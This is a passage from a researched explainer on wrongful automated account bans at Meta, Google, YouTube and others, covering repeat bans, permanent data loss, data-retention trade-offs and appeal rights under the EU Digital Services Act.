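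| OpenAI, June 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | All affected users, according to OpenAI | "An issue", with no cause given |
| Google, November 2026 | One confirmed | Within a day | The developer | A mistake by anti-hijacking systems |

Discord was the slowest of these firms to notice its error, but it gave the fullest explanation. Google quickly restored the account of one person who had a viral post, but that case doesn't show how long other people wait.

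Google also promised to let more users recover suspended accounts by text message. This should work well when Google suspects that a hijacker has taken over an account, because the owner can prove who they are. It would not help someone like Ryan, the former teacher whom Instagram accused of child sexual exploitation, because nobody doubted that the account was his.

### What Meta has admitted

Meta's record over 2025 and 2026 is longer than any of these and much harder to interpret. Meta has admitted one mass error, a series of individual mistakes and several election-season faults, but has denied that they amount to a wider problem.

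In June 2025, thousands of Facebook Groups disappeared. Many were about parenting, pets, Pokémon or mechanical keyboards, and some had millions of members. Meta told Social Media Today that a "technical error" had affected some groups and that it had resolved the problem. Many administrators received a message telling them to expect their group back within 48 hours. Users blamed faulty AI, but Meta did not confirm this or say what the error was.

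Meta's admissions of error in individual cases mostly followed questions from journalists. In August 2025 the television station KGO asked Meta about three banned users, including Charles Fossett-Lee, who runs a children's gym in Santa Barbara, and Diego Urbina, who was 19. Meta had banned both men, citing child sexual exploitation. Urbina said Meta rejected his appeal in less than a minute. After KGO's inquiry, Meta restored both men's accounts and said its teams had found that the bans were mistakes (Woodrow, 2025, *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts*). Meta stood by the third user's ban but didn't explain why.

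More viewers then wrote in, and ABC7 News sent Meta about 70 account names on 12 August. Some users got their accounts back within two days. The station asked Meta four more times how many of those accounts it had restored, but had received no answer by the time of its September report.

Other users also regained their accounts after journalists took up their cases. The 21-year-old in Texas got her account back about seven hours after the BBC raised her case, and Yassmine Boussihmed got hers back in the week the BBC sent questions about her. Athenia Rodney, whose accounts hackers had seized, sent Meta identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the New York Times intervened, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026).

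These cases prove that Meta wrongly labelled some people as child abusers and that its ordinary appeals process failed to correct the mistakes. But journalists hear from people who feel wronged and pick the cases that look strongest, so KGO's two successes out of three do not mean that two-thirds of such bans are mistaken.

The Times published its investigation in July 2026. It covered Rodney, Camille Hanson's English-teaching business and several others. Besides the 13% cut in mistakes, Meta claimed in reply that its new AI tools catch 10% more violations than human staff. Both claims may well be true. Wrongful bans could still become more common, because a firm that automates its reviews can carry out more of them. If mistakes per decision fall by 13% and the number of decisions rises by 15%, the number of mistakes is

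0.87 × 1.15 ≈ 1.00

times what it was before, so there is no improvement at all in the number of people wronged.

Meta also blamed its older tools for the five bans that the newspaper raised. If the older tools made the mistakes and the newer ones are more accurate, Meta has a good reason to run the newer tools on the accounts that the older ones banned, and to have people check the cases where the two disagree. A better classifier would not help Hanson if Meta applied it only to accounts that are still open.

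In autumn 2026 Meta blamed faults in its systems for restrictions on President Lula's campaign, the suspension of the No Kings Coalition and the removal of a Florida Senate candidate's page. The Brazilian newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported that Meta staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts faced restrictions that his opponent's did not. Wallace reports that federal prosecutors in Brazil sued the company on 21 October and that, as of early November, the electoral court had not decided whether to fine it.

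### What users allege

Many more people say that Meta banned them wrongly, and more than 500 of them contacted the BBC. Petitions against the bans had over 36,000 signatures in August 2025 and over 60,000 by July 2026. These counts are weak evidence of how many bans were wrongful, because people can sign in sympathy or after a ban they deserved, and most victims probably never sign. The total number of wrongful bans is not public, and Meta said in August 2025 that it had seen no evidence of a significant increase in mistakes.

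Users also allege that a tougher campaign against child exploitation swept up innocent people, and some evidence supports this. Meta said in July 2025 that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery involving children. Minhee Choi, a member of South Korea's parliament, said Meta's Korean office had described a global crackdown on such material, according to BGR's *If You Were Banned From Instagram, AI Might Be To Blame*. Meta's guidelines of 18 July 2025 also allowed it to disable an entire account for liking or saving abusive content, where they had previously mentioned only restricting certain features (Schneider, 2025, *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts*). But Instagram had banned Ryan in May, so the new wording can't explain his first ban.

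Another common allegation is that no human reads the appeals. Urbina called the process "AI checking AI". *What Meta Took*, Tom Wellborn's own account of his dispute with Meta over its social network Threads, describes three suspensions and three appeals without any sign that a person read what he wrote. According to Notebookcheck's *Instagram*, Meta said in March 2026 that people would keep the lead on its most critical decisions, such as appeals against account suspensions. This is hard to reconcile with Urbina's one-minute rejection in 2025, and users have reported similar treatment since Meta made the promise.

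Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile and two Instagram accounts on 24 September 2026. She told CBC News that she stayed awake for about 26 hours trying to appeal. When she did submit an appeal, Meta closed the case within minutes and barred her from appealing again. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on the Canadian press reports, adds that only chatbots would answer her and that Meta never told her which rule her Facebook account had broken. A quick rejection suggests automation but doesn't prove it, and nobody outside Meta can confirm that Ault's ban was wrong. The Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's decisions, has nevertheless criticised how the company handles disabled accounts.

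The evidence for another wave in May 2026 is weaker. OECD's *Meta's AI-Driven Account Purge Causes Mass Suspensions and Follower Losses* (2026), a machine-written summary of news coverage, describes a drive against underage, fake and inactive accounts that also suspended legitimate users, especially in Taiwan. It names the celebrities Lee Yufen and Sunny Wang among those affected, but gives no count of the mistakes.

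### What full restoration involves

When Meta says it "restored" an account, the owner may still not have everything back. An account is a collection of records, of which the login is only one, and a ban can change many of them at once.

An account's photos, messages and posts also have to survive the ban, and the owner has to be able to use them. Organisers of the No Kings protests said their Instagram page was invisible to the public for about 90 minutes, but administrators could not get into it for several hours. The page would have looked restored to the public by mid-afternoon, while administrators were still locked out.

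Followers are more complicated to restore because each one is a connection between two accounts. If the platform deletes those connections when it bans an account, the owner will have no followers when the account is restored. Someone who was never banned can also lose followers when the platform bans the people who follow them. The Taiwanese follower losses may include both fake accounts that Meta rightly removed and real fans it removed by mistake. Meta can return the real fans only by restoring their accounts with the connections intact.

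A wrongful action can also leave a strike, a mark that counts towards a later penalty. Suppose a platform bans people at five strikes, and a wrongful action has given a user her third. If the platform restores the post but leaves the strike on her record, she is two offences from a ban rather than three. She may not find out until a small, genuine violation gets her banned months later, when it will be hard to trace the ban to the original mistake.

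Bans also spread to linked accounts. Fossett-Lee lost his gym's Facebook and Instagram accounts, a personal account and an account for his husky. Meta restored the husky's account. Tina Peterson had linked her teenage son's account to her own to protect him, and lost both. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1219* records users who said they had lost their Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp accounts together. When a firm reverses the first ban, it needs to check the linked accounts and reverse every action that depended on that ban.

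A restriction on one service can also cut off income from another. In November 2026 the developer Ed Andersen tried to pay in a shop with his Android phone. He said that Google froze his payments account, that the freeze stopped his advertising income, and that YouTube then suspended him from the programme that pays its creators. Andersen still had his Google account, so a check of login access alone would have found nothing wrong. To undo all the restrictions, a firm has to know which one triggered which, and many firms probably keep no such record. It would be better to stop restrictions from spreading, and Andersen argued that Google should block individual services rather than whole accounts. Google says it already does this when people misuse its AI tools, but its anti-hijacking systems can still lock someone out of everything.

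A firm may block a person's devices as well as their accounts. In *Banned from Instagram with no right of appeal*, Tims describes a clothing designer and events promoter whose business and personal accounts Meta deleted for alleged violence and incitement, six days after he had sold 1,500 tickets for a dance event in London. Tims found nothing violent in the designer's work except some toy weapons. Meta had also blocked his devices' internet addresses, so he could not open a new account. If a firm restored the accounts of someone in his position but kept the address block, that person might still be unable to use them from home.

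The last record is the one that set off the ban, which I'll call the stored signal. It might be an image's fingerprint, a high risk score, a note that the user liked a certain post, or a pattern of activity, such as the rapid reading that triggered Meta's security system in the No Kings case. It is the easiest record to overlook because the user never sees it.

### Repeat bans

A firm can lift a ban by changing the account's status from "banned" to "active". If it does nothing else, the stored signal and the rule that turned it into a ban both remain, so the software will probably ban the account again the next time it checks.

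The second ban may not come immediately, because systems check accounts at different times and scores can sit close to the threshold. Let q be the chance that one check bans the restored account again. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one new ban after n checks is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If each weekly check has a 5% chance of banning a restored user again, the user has a 40% chance of losing the account within 10 weeks and a 74% chance within 26. A rate that would look tolerable in a single test would therefore leave most of the wronged users banned again within six months. The chance per check is also likely to be high for these users, since the system has already misjudged them all.

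Several reported cases fit this mechanism, although Meta has not disclosed the cause of any of them. Five minutes after Boussihmed thanked the BBC for the return of her accounts, Instagram suspended her personal account again, but not the dress shop's. She had very little time to commit a new offence, so a leftover signal on the personal account seems to me the most likely explanation, though a restoration that failed halfway would look the same from outside.

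Ryan's case is less clear. His second ban came hours after the BBC contacted Meta, and it extended to Facebook, which had not banned him before. Meta may have stored the accusation against him as a person and applied it to his Facebook account through a link between the accounts. But a human moderator had apparently upheld his first ban in June, and the press inquiry may have led another reviewer to agree. If so, Meta's staff disagreed, and clearing any stored accusation would not have been enough unless Meta had also recorded why it overturned the first decision.

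A third case probably has a different cause. The Next Web describes an influencer whose account Meta restored, banned again days later on copyright grounds, and then restored once more. Because the stated reason was new, the original signal may not have been involved. Someone may have filed a copyright complaint, or old complaints may have been pending while the account was closed. The tech writer M.G. Siegler lost his accounts three times, and Wellborn reports three suspensions on Threads, but without Meta's reasons we can't tell whether the same fault kept recurring in either case.

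Firms could prevent many repeat bans by testing an account before they reopen it. They would run the current system on the account, without letting it take any action, to see whether it would impose the ban again. If it would, the firm should remove the signal or correct the rule that triggered it before reopening the account. After a mass error, running the same test on every affected account would show whether the repair had worked. For Discord, the test would mean uploading the chessboards again and checking that a match paused the uploads, that a reviewer could clear the user, and that the pause then ended.

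To prevent repeat bans, the firm can record that a reviewer has cleared a particular picture, like or pattern of activity, and stop the software from acting on that evidence again while still letting it respond to anything new. This is safer than exempting restored accounts from automated enforcement altogether, which would make them valuable to criminals, who could buy or hijack one and use it freely. Hackers had already taken over Rodney's accounts once.

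New evidence can be wrong too, so for a few months after restoring an account, the firm could also require a person to approve any further ban, except where delay would be dangerous. The reviewer would need to see the earlier error and why the ban was reversed. Otherwise, the same misleading signal might well lead them to repeat the mistake.

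## Losses that restoration cannot undo

A firm can return an account with every photo and follower in place, delete the signal that caused the ban, and still leave the owner worse off than before the ban. Some losses happen while the account is closed, and others come from records the firm can't change, such as a police file.

### Four ways a loss becomes permanent

The simplest such loss occurs when a firm erases a user's data. In 2021 Google closed the account of Mark, a father in San Francisco, over medical photos of his son, and in 2022 it told him it was deleting the account permanently. The account held more than a decade of emails, contacts and photos, according to The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022). Once Google erases them, overturning the ban would give him only an empty account.

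Restoration can also come too late for speech and trade that depend on timing, as happened to the No Kings Coalition on the day of its protests. Cassio, a father in Houston, came close to a similar loss when Google disabled his Gmail account while he was buying a house. Asking to use a different email address made his mortgage broker suspicious until his estate agent vouched for him.

An accusation can spread beyond the firm that made it. In 2023 Jennifer Watkins, a medical worker in Australia, lost her Google account after one of her seven-year-old sons used it to upload a video of his bottom to YouTube. Google eventually restored the account, according to a New York Times story in the NZ Herald. By then it had reported the video to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for suspected abuse material. The centre can add such a video to its database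 of known images and decide whether to tell the police. Restoring her account does not withdraw the report. Such reports are not always right. The digital rights group EFF cites 75 accounts that LinkedIn reported to European authorities in the second half of 2021; manual review confirmed abuse material in only 31 of them.

SmarterArticles reports that Jasmine Ault, a Toronto marketer whose appeal Meta closed within minutes, said prospective clients could no longer see her portfolio and friends might assume she had blocked them. Compensation might cover a lost client, but it can't repair a friendship with someone who thinks she blocked them.

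Keeping data for longer protects people only against erasure. Faster review gives clients and friends less time to drift away. To limit the damage from accusations, a firm has to check each one carefully before sending it and, if the accusation turns out to be wrong, send a correction to everyone who received it.

### How long firms keep a banned user's data

Google's *Your account is disabled* gives no retention period for disabled accounts. If an appeal fails and the user does nothing more, Google disables the account permanently and considers it for deletion. The company is more precise about accounts that nobody is trying to recover. Under Google's *Updating our inactive account policies*, it may delete a personal account after two years without use. It keeps cancelled advertising accounts for six months and emails a warning 30 days before deleting them, according to Search Engine Land's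 *Google Ads to permanently delete canceled accounts after six months*.

Meta gives people 180 days to appeal a suspension, after which they can't get another review, AARP reports. This deadline for users doesn't guarantee that their data will survive a failed appeal. In Camille Hanson's case, Meta announced the deletion a week after she appealed, according to Notebookcheck.

Firms often refuse appeals within days or even minutes, but take months to correct their mistakes. The Los Angeles business in the first section waited 155 days. In New Zealand, the broadcaster RNZ referred 18 suspended accounts to Meta, which reinstated 15, including some that it had suspended as far back as March and refused to restore on appeal. If Meta had erased accounts as soon as their appeals failed, it could not have restored them. Firms therefore need to keep account data long after they first refuse an appeal.

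Firms sometimes keep data for longer than they promise, which is lucky for the people affected, but nobody can rely on it. Google took four months to restore the account of a mother in Colorado whose nine-year-old had uploaded a video of himself dancing naked. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices* points out that, by Google's own statements, it should have deleted her data well before then. Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* reports that YouTube once restored content two years after removing it.

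### YouTube and the Syrian war

In the summer of 2017 YouTube began using machine-learning software to find extremist videos so that it could remove propaganda from groups such as Islamic State faster. But civilians and activists had also uploaded footage of air strikes and executions to document them. Within a few days some 900 channels about Syria disappeared, according to the Benton Institute's *Erasing History*.

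CNN's *YouTube and Syria* (2017) reports that the software wrongly flagged a video from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties, even though it contained nothing graphic. YouTube also suspended and then restored the account of Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, after flagging videos he had posted years earlier. Chris Woods, who founded Airwars, said that nobody knew how much material had been permanently lost.

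The best estimates come from the Syrian Archive, which copies footage of the war to its own servers and then checks what is still online. By June 2020 it had saved 1,748,358 YouTube videos, of which 361,061, or 21%, were no longer available. Users had taken some of these down themselves, so the figure overstates what YouTube removed from the collection. But it also leaves out every video that YouTube deleted before the archive could copy it. Human Rights Watch notes that in early 2020 about half of the videos that YouTube's software flagged and the company removed came down before any user had seen them, so no outside archive could have saved them.

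The archive also helped restore more than 650,000 videos to YouTube, according to AFP's *Activists in race to save digital trace of Syria war* (2021), though that was only a fraction of what YouTube had deleted. The channel of Al-Mutez Billah, a citizen-journalist, was never restored. He could not appeal because Islamic State had executed him for his work three years before YouTube's software deleted the channel. Living witnesses often can't appeal either, because going online to defend a video may be a serious risk for a civilian under siege. Citizen Evidence Lab's *YouTube Removals Threaten Evidence and the People that Provide it* (2017) argues that the people who post the most valuable footage are often the least able to contest its removal.

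In August 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, largely on the basis of seven videos of killings posted on social media. Public videos are especially important to that court because its investigators, unlike national police, can't force a company to hand over videos it has removed.

War crimes cases also take a long time. On 29 July 2025, French magistrates issued an arrest warrant for Syria's former president, Bashar al-Assad, over chemical attacks in 2013, according to JusticeInfo's *Assad targeted by new French arrest warrant*. According to the International Commission of Jurists (2025) and its partners, the French case began with a complaint and evidence from the Syrian Archive and two other organisations. It is not public how much of that evidence YouTube had removed, but a retention period of months would be far too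 short for a case that takes 12 years.

Many of YouTube's removals may have been correct under its rules, since an execution video can be both propaganda and evidence. But hiding a video and erasing it are separate decisions, and only erasing it causes a permanent loss. In 2018, Facebook took down pages and accounts linked to Myanmar's military, which had used the platform to stir up hatred of the Rohingya minority, but it preserved the data and in August 2020 gave some of it to United Nations investigators. Preserved evidence helps only those who can get access to it, however, and that same month Facebook opposed a request from Gambia, which was suing Myanmar for genocide, arguing that American law barred it from disclosing users' communications.

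Human rights groups have asked platforms to set up independent archives for this material. The platforms were receptive but had not created any by May 2022, according to Human Rights Watch's *When War Crimes Evidence Disappears* (2022).

### The fathers whom police cleared

Mark took the photos in February 2021 because his toddler's penis was swollen. A nurse asked to see pictures before a video appointment, and the doctor prescribed antibiotics, which cured the infection. But Mark's phone had automatically copied the photos to Google.

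Google suspended about 270,000 accounts over child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2022. About 90% of what it reports matches previously identified images, according to *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* (Jasper, 2022). For the rest, software flags new images that resemble known abuse, and a trained reviewer confirms them. Mark's photos were new, so software and reviewers had to interpret them without information about the doctor's appointment.

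Two days later Google closed his account. Google was also his phone company, so he lost his phone number too. Without the number or his email, he couldn't receive the security codes for his other accounts. Google rejected his appeal within days and gave no further explanation.

Within a week of the photos, police had obtained warrants for everything in Mark's account. The investigator found that no crime had occurred and tried to contact Mark, but the ban had cut off his phone number and email address. Mark needed that finding to contest the ban, but he only learned of it from a letter in December, ten months after he was banned.

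Mark appealed again with the police report, and Google refused again. It said its reviewers had seen no rash in the photos and had also found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark no longer had access to the video but thought it was probably an innocent family moment. He considered suing, then decided it was not worth $7,000.

The same thing happened to Cassio in Houston a day after it happened to Mark. The police quickly cleared him after he showed a detective his messages with the paediatrician, but he didn't get his account back either. EFF suggested that the timing might be a coincidence or a sign of a flaw in Google's software or its human review. A lookback review of the new images that Google flagged that week could have shown which it was.

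Google stood by both decisions, so it would dispute that they were wrong. But the police had seen all of Mark's account, and Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor who studies these crimes, agreed with them that medical images do not count as abuse. The clearinghouse had nevertheless included both boys in its count of more than 4,260 potential new child victims for 2021. Kashmir Hill, who reported the story, later said that neither father had recovered his account, though one had retrieved some of his data from the copy Google gave the police for their investigation, which happened to be the only backup.

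### What Google changed

In October 2022 Google promised to give more detailed reasons for suspensions and to let people submit documents from independent professionals or the police. Mark had already sent Google a police report and it had made no difference, so accepting such documents would help only if reviewers gave them weight.

The evidence since then isn't encouraging. In 2023, Google told Watkins the problem was child exploitation, a more specific reason than it first gave Mark. But it rejected her repeated appeals, and its customer service agents said the video broke the rules even if it was a child's oblivious act. Google restored her account a day after a reporter asked about it. The Colorado mother also got her account back only after the Times intervened, and Google did not tell her it was active again, according to *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images*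 (2023).

In June 2023 Google changed its published policy so that, for some violations, it reviews only the first two appeals and closes the rest. It also doesn't let people download their data after a ban for child abuse content. A father in Mark's position today could use up both appeals before the police finished investigating.

### Keeping errors reversible

Engineers can prevent many of these losses by making deletion slow and hard to do by accident. When a firm bans someone, its software should first deactivate the account, hiding it and blocking the login but leaving the data intact. Erasure should be a separate step, taken only after a fixed delay and a warning to the user, and no single command should be able to do both.

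A **legal hold** is a mark on a record that pauses its scheduled deletion. The deletion software must check for this mark before it erases anything. Firms use holds to preserve evidence for courts and police, but an open appeal or a suspected mass error should trigger one too.

The last protection is an independent backup, a copy that would survive whatever destroyed the original. This independence mattered when Google accidentally deleted systems belonging to UniSuper, an Australian pension fund.

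In early 2023, Google staff used an internal tool to set up a private cloud for UniSuper, a set of virtual computers reserved for one customer. They left one field blank. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), the software then defaulted to a fixed term of one year, which nobody knew it would do. When the term ended in 2024, the software deleted the private cloud. Google normally warns customers before a deletion they have requested, but UniSuper had not requested one, so Google sent no warning.

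UniSuper had kept duplicates in two locations to guard against failures, and the deletion wiped out both, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google Cloud environment was deleted*. Duplicates like these protect against a fire or a broken disk, but not against a mistaken instruction, because the system applies the instruction to every copy. UniSuper was able to recover because it also had backups outside the deleted system, some in a separate Google storage service and some with another provider.

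A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that each of two copies has a 1% chance of being lost in a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing both is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 0.01%. Now suppose there is a 0.5% chance that one faulty command deletes both. The chance of losing everything is then at least 0.5%, which is 50 times as high, and adding more copies within reach of the same command would not lower it.

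Recovery still took several days of round-the-clock work, and UniSuper's online services were down for nine days, as iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup* reports. Afterwards Google retired the tool, corrected the deletion behaviour and manually checked every other private cloud of that type for the same fault. Google said it already had strong safeguards, including delayed deletion, advance notice and human involvement, but none of them stopped this deletion. Safeguards have to cover every way data can be deleted, including those used by the firm's own staff and software, and the same applies when AI agents have permission to delete data.

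### The value of waiting

Delay has drawbacks, so a firm needs a way to decide how much of it is worthwhile. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, considers a similar problem, whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be if left alone. The owner can develop preserved land later but can't undo development. If better information is coming, preserving the land has an extra value that a simple comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out.

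Let X be the net benefit of erasing a banned user's data, which is negative if the user turns out to be innocent. A firm that must decide now can get, on average, the larger of E[X] and zero, where E means the average over all the possibilities. A firm that waits until it knows the truth gets E[max(X, 0)], because it erases the data only when X is positive. The second amount is never smaller than the first, ignoring any losses from the delay.

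Suppose that 90% of banned users are guilty. Erasing a guilty user's data brings a benefit of 2 units, because the firm has less to store and less that could leak. Erasing an innocent user's data does 15 units of harm. If the firm erases everything now, the average result per user is

0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 15 = 0.3,

which is slightly better than keeping everything forever. But if it waits for an appeal that reliably identifies the innocent users, it can erase only the guilty users' data and get

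0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

Waiting is therefore worth 1.5 units. If holding the data reduces that value by 0.1 units a month, the firm should be willing to wait up to 15 months, enough to cover the ten months Mark waited for his letter.

The result depends heavily on the quality of the appeal. If the appeal clears only 60% of the innocent users and the firm erases the rest, waiting is worth 0.9 units, or nine months. If the appeal repeats the original decision, waiting is worth nothing, because the firm learns nothing. A firm with a worthless appeals process could correctly argue that there is little point in keeping the data, but the right response would be to fix the appeals.

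Useful information can also arrive after the last appeal. In a comment submitted for the Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), an Instagram user of more than 15 years writes that Meta permanently closed her account over copyright complaints that the rights holder later formally withdrew. She says she sent Meta the retractions, but the account stayed closed. Meta can act on the retractions as long as her data exist.

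### Privacy and dangerous material

Firms object that privacy law does not let them keep everything. Facebook told Human Rights Watch in 2020 that it was legally required to delete removed content after a period that varied with the type of abuse. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation bars firms from keeping personal data longer than their purpose requires, and it gives people a right to erasure. That right does not cover data needed for legal claims, and someone who needs their data for a claim can ask a firm to store it without otherwise using it. Keeping data for as long as a genuine dispute lasts fits these rules much better than keeping it indefinitely.

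The privacy concern is more serious for footage like that from Syria. A government could use a permanent store of protest and war videos to identify the people who appear in them or filmed them. Firms should therefore keep files for a limited period by default, extend it only for a specific dispute or investigation, restrict access and record who opens the files, and let users have their own data erased earlier if no investigation needs it.

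A platform can hide dangerous material at once and postpone only the erasure, which addresses others' concern that delay leaves the material in place. Arrow and Fisher's argument does not justify a delay in hiding it, because once strangers have copied a picture of a child, nobody can recall the copies. Even an innocent family photo may need to stay blocked. Dave Willner, a Stanford fellow who has worked on safety at several large technology companies, told the Times that paedophiles collect and share pictures that parents took innocently.

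Google had good reason to withhold the photos of Mark's son, but not his calendar or contacts. The archivist Jason Scott has argued that the law should require companies to give people their data even after closing an account for breaking the rules. A company could not return illegal images, and a real offender's account might contain others that its software had missed. But it could still return contacts, calendars and the text of emails, and wait until the police closed their case before releasing any pictures. The police had already closed Mark's case.

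## Appeals and independent review

Mark's only options were to ask Google to reconsider or to sue it. People in the EU have more. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that bans someone has to explain why and consider a free complaint, which it may not leave entirely to software. A user who still disagrees can take the dispute to an independent body, though the platform doesn't have to follow that body's decision.

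Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin, has tried to use these rights. In May 2026 he found that Instagram had closed two of his accounts, one for a podcast on queer and migrant life and one for a project that lends equipment to queer and trans artists. Both were linked to his Facebook account, which Meta had already taken down. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Meta's email gave no specific reason for the Facebook ban. When Soza Martínez clicked the link to appeal, he saw a message that Meta was reviewing his documents, although he hadn't sent any. Nobody outside Meta can say whether the ban was wrong, but the law still entitled him to a proper explanation and a working complaint process.

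The text of the Act, as the Council of the EU (2022) published it, gives a banned user three kinds of protection:

| Step | What the platform must do | Time limits | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of reasons (Article 17) | Tell the user what it did, why, and how to challenge it | By the day the restriction starts | The platform has no electronic contact details for the user; the content was deceptive bulk advertising; a public authority ordered the action |
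| Internal complaint (Article 20) | Take complaints online and free of charge, and reverse unfounded decisions | The user has at least six months from being told; the platform must act "without undue delay" | Firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets; people who keep sending plainly unfounded complaints |
| Outside review (Article 21) | Engage in good faith with a certified body that the user chooses | The body has 90 days, or up to 180 for highly complex disputes | The same small firms; disputes already resolved on the same content and grounds |

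A firm that outgrows the small-business exception normally gets another 12 months before Articles 20 and 21 apply to it. The exception never covers platforms that the European Commission has designated as very large, such as Facebook and Instagram.

Article 17 applies to any firm that stores content for its users, including cloud storage providers. Articles 20 and 21 apply only to online platforms, which spread users' content to the public. A European in Mark's position could therefore demand reasons for losing his private photo storage, but might have no right to an internal complaint or an outside review.

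### The statement of reasons

A platform must give the user a statement when it removes, hides or demotes a post, stops payments, or suspends an account because it considers the user's content illegal or against its terms. The statement must include the facts the platform relied on, whether it acted on someone's report, and whether software found the content or helped decide the case. If the platform thinks the user broke its terms, it must also identify the term and explain how the content broke it.

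The Act requires reasons that are "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" and that let the user appeal effectively. Ströbele Romero found that Meta often says the user broke "a" guideline without naming it. Several Berlin clubs that lost their Instagram pages in spring 2026 said they had received no reason. Meta replied that it gives reasons in accordance with the DSA.

A sensible test is whether the user could write a relevant appeal after reading the statement. Soza Martínez could not, because he didn't know which post, if any, he had to defend. If his account of the email is accurate, Meta probably did not meet the standard.

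### A complaint that software may not decide alone

Article 20 lets users complain about lost accounts, removed posts and lost income from their content. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. The platform must handle complaints in a timely, diligent and non-arbitrary way, explain its decision, and tell the user that outside review is available.

The platform has no fixed deadline for answering. A shop that has been locked out for three months would have to argue that the delay was "undue", and the platform could reply that it had many complaints to get through.

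The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to decide appeals under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. This rules out a model that rejects appeals without any human involvement, but it is less clear whether a worker may simply approve the model's recommendations. Someone who approved one every ten seconds would get through 2,880 in an eight-hour day and would correct very few mistakes. The Act doesn't say how long the person must spend on each appeal, or require them to look at anything the software missed.

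Wallace's figures on how far language models have replaced Meta's reviewers cover the whole world, so they don't show how Meta handles European complaints. Netzpolitik.org, the German news site that covered Soza Martínez's case, asked Meta whether it guarantees human oversight of appeals. It also asked how an appeal could work if the system that imposed the ban also judged the complaint. Meta did not answer either question.

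Even reaching a person may not help. Ann Austin, who founded the Hamburg arts platform PRAZZLE Arts, paid for Meta's subscription service solely because it promised access to human support staff. She spoke to someone once, but they couldn't help her, and after a few months Meta permanently disabled the platform's Instagram account. Some festivals that PRAZZLE Arts worked with have stopped replying to her.

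After a warning, platforms must also stop processing complaints, for a reasonable period, from people who frequently send "manifestly unfounded" ones. This protects the queue from spam. But if the appeals system keeps repeating an original mistake, a wronged user who keeps complaining will look like someone who keeps sending unfounded complaints. The Act requires a case-by-case assessment to guard against this, but that is difficult to do properly at YouTube's scale of about 1.5 million such suspensions in six months.

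### Taking the dispute outside

A user can choose any certified dispute settlement body that covers the dispute. They don't have to wait for the internal complaint to fail, and they can go to court at any stage. National regulators certify the bodies for up to five years at a time. Each body must be independent of platforms and users, have relevant expertise, and pay its members in a way that doesn't depend on who wins.

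*The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that there were eleven certified bodies in September 2026. Users take almost no financial risk. Review is free or has a nominal fee, and a platform that loses must pay the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses doesn't have to repay the platform's costs unless they manifestly acted in bad faith.

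The main weakness is that the review body cannot impose its decision. The platform has to take part in good faith, but it can leave the account closed even after a ruling in the user's favour.

### Default decisions and the missing evidence

The best figures on account bans come from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026. The Appeals Centre, a certified body with reviewers in Dublin, received more than 24,000 disputes that year, mostly about Facebook and Instagram, and about 12,400 were eligible.

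For an eligible account ban, the Appeals Centre asks the platform for the last piece of content that allegedly broke the rules. Its reviewers decide whether the ban was consistent with the platform's policies, taking human rights into account. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Appeals Centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour.

The Appeals Centre made about 10,200 decisions, of which 7,378 (72%) were default decisions. Reviewers saw the content in the remaining nearly 3,000 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. Appeals bodies are supposed to give people a second opinion, but the Appeals Centre could not do this in most cases because its reviewers had not seen the content.

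Appeals against account bans fared worst. The Appeals Centre began accepting them in June 2025 and had received more than 14,000 by the end of March 2026. Over 5,000 were within its scope, but platforms had supplied the content in fewer than 150 of those.

A default decision is in the user's favour, but it may not get their account restored. The reviewers haven't seen the content, so they can't say that the user was innocent, and the decision gives the platform no new information that might persuade it to reverse the ban. The decision also isn't binding. The Appeals Centre says it hears every week from people frustrated by this, and it doesn't get consistent information about whether platforms carry out its decisions.

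A platform that loses by default has to pay for the review, but it avoids the work of locating the content and a reasoned decision that it was wrong. If nobody penalises it for withholding evidence, doing so may be its cheapest option.

When platforms did supply the content, the Appeals Centre overturned 35% of the bans. It would be tempting to conclude that about a third of account bans are wrong, but the figure can't support this. Suppose, to use round numbers, that there were 5,000 eligible cases, that reviewers saw the content in 150, and that they overturned 52. If all the other 4,850 bans were correct, the wrongful share would be

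52 / 5,000 ≈ 1%.

If all of them were mistakes, it would be

(52 + 4,850) / 5,000 ≈ 98%.

The true figure is presumably somewhere in the middle, but we can't infer it from the 35%, because the reviewed cases weren't a random sample. Platforms may find it easier to produce the evidence when the violation is obvious. For example, TikTok sent the Appeals Centre a Dutch user's post praising someone for throwing a brick into an apartment, and reviewers upheld that ban. If most of the supplied cases were like this, 35% would be too low for the eligible disputes as a whole. It could still be too high for all bans, since people who know they broke the rules are less likely to complain.

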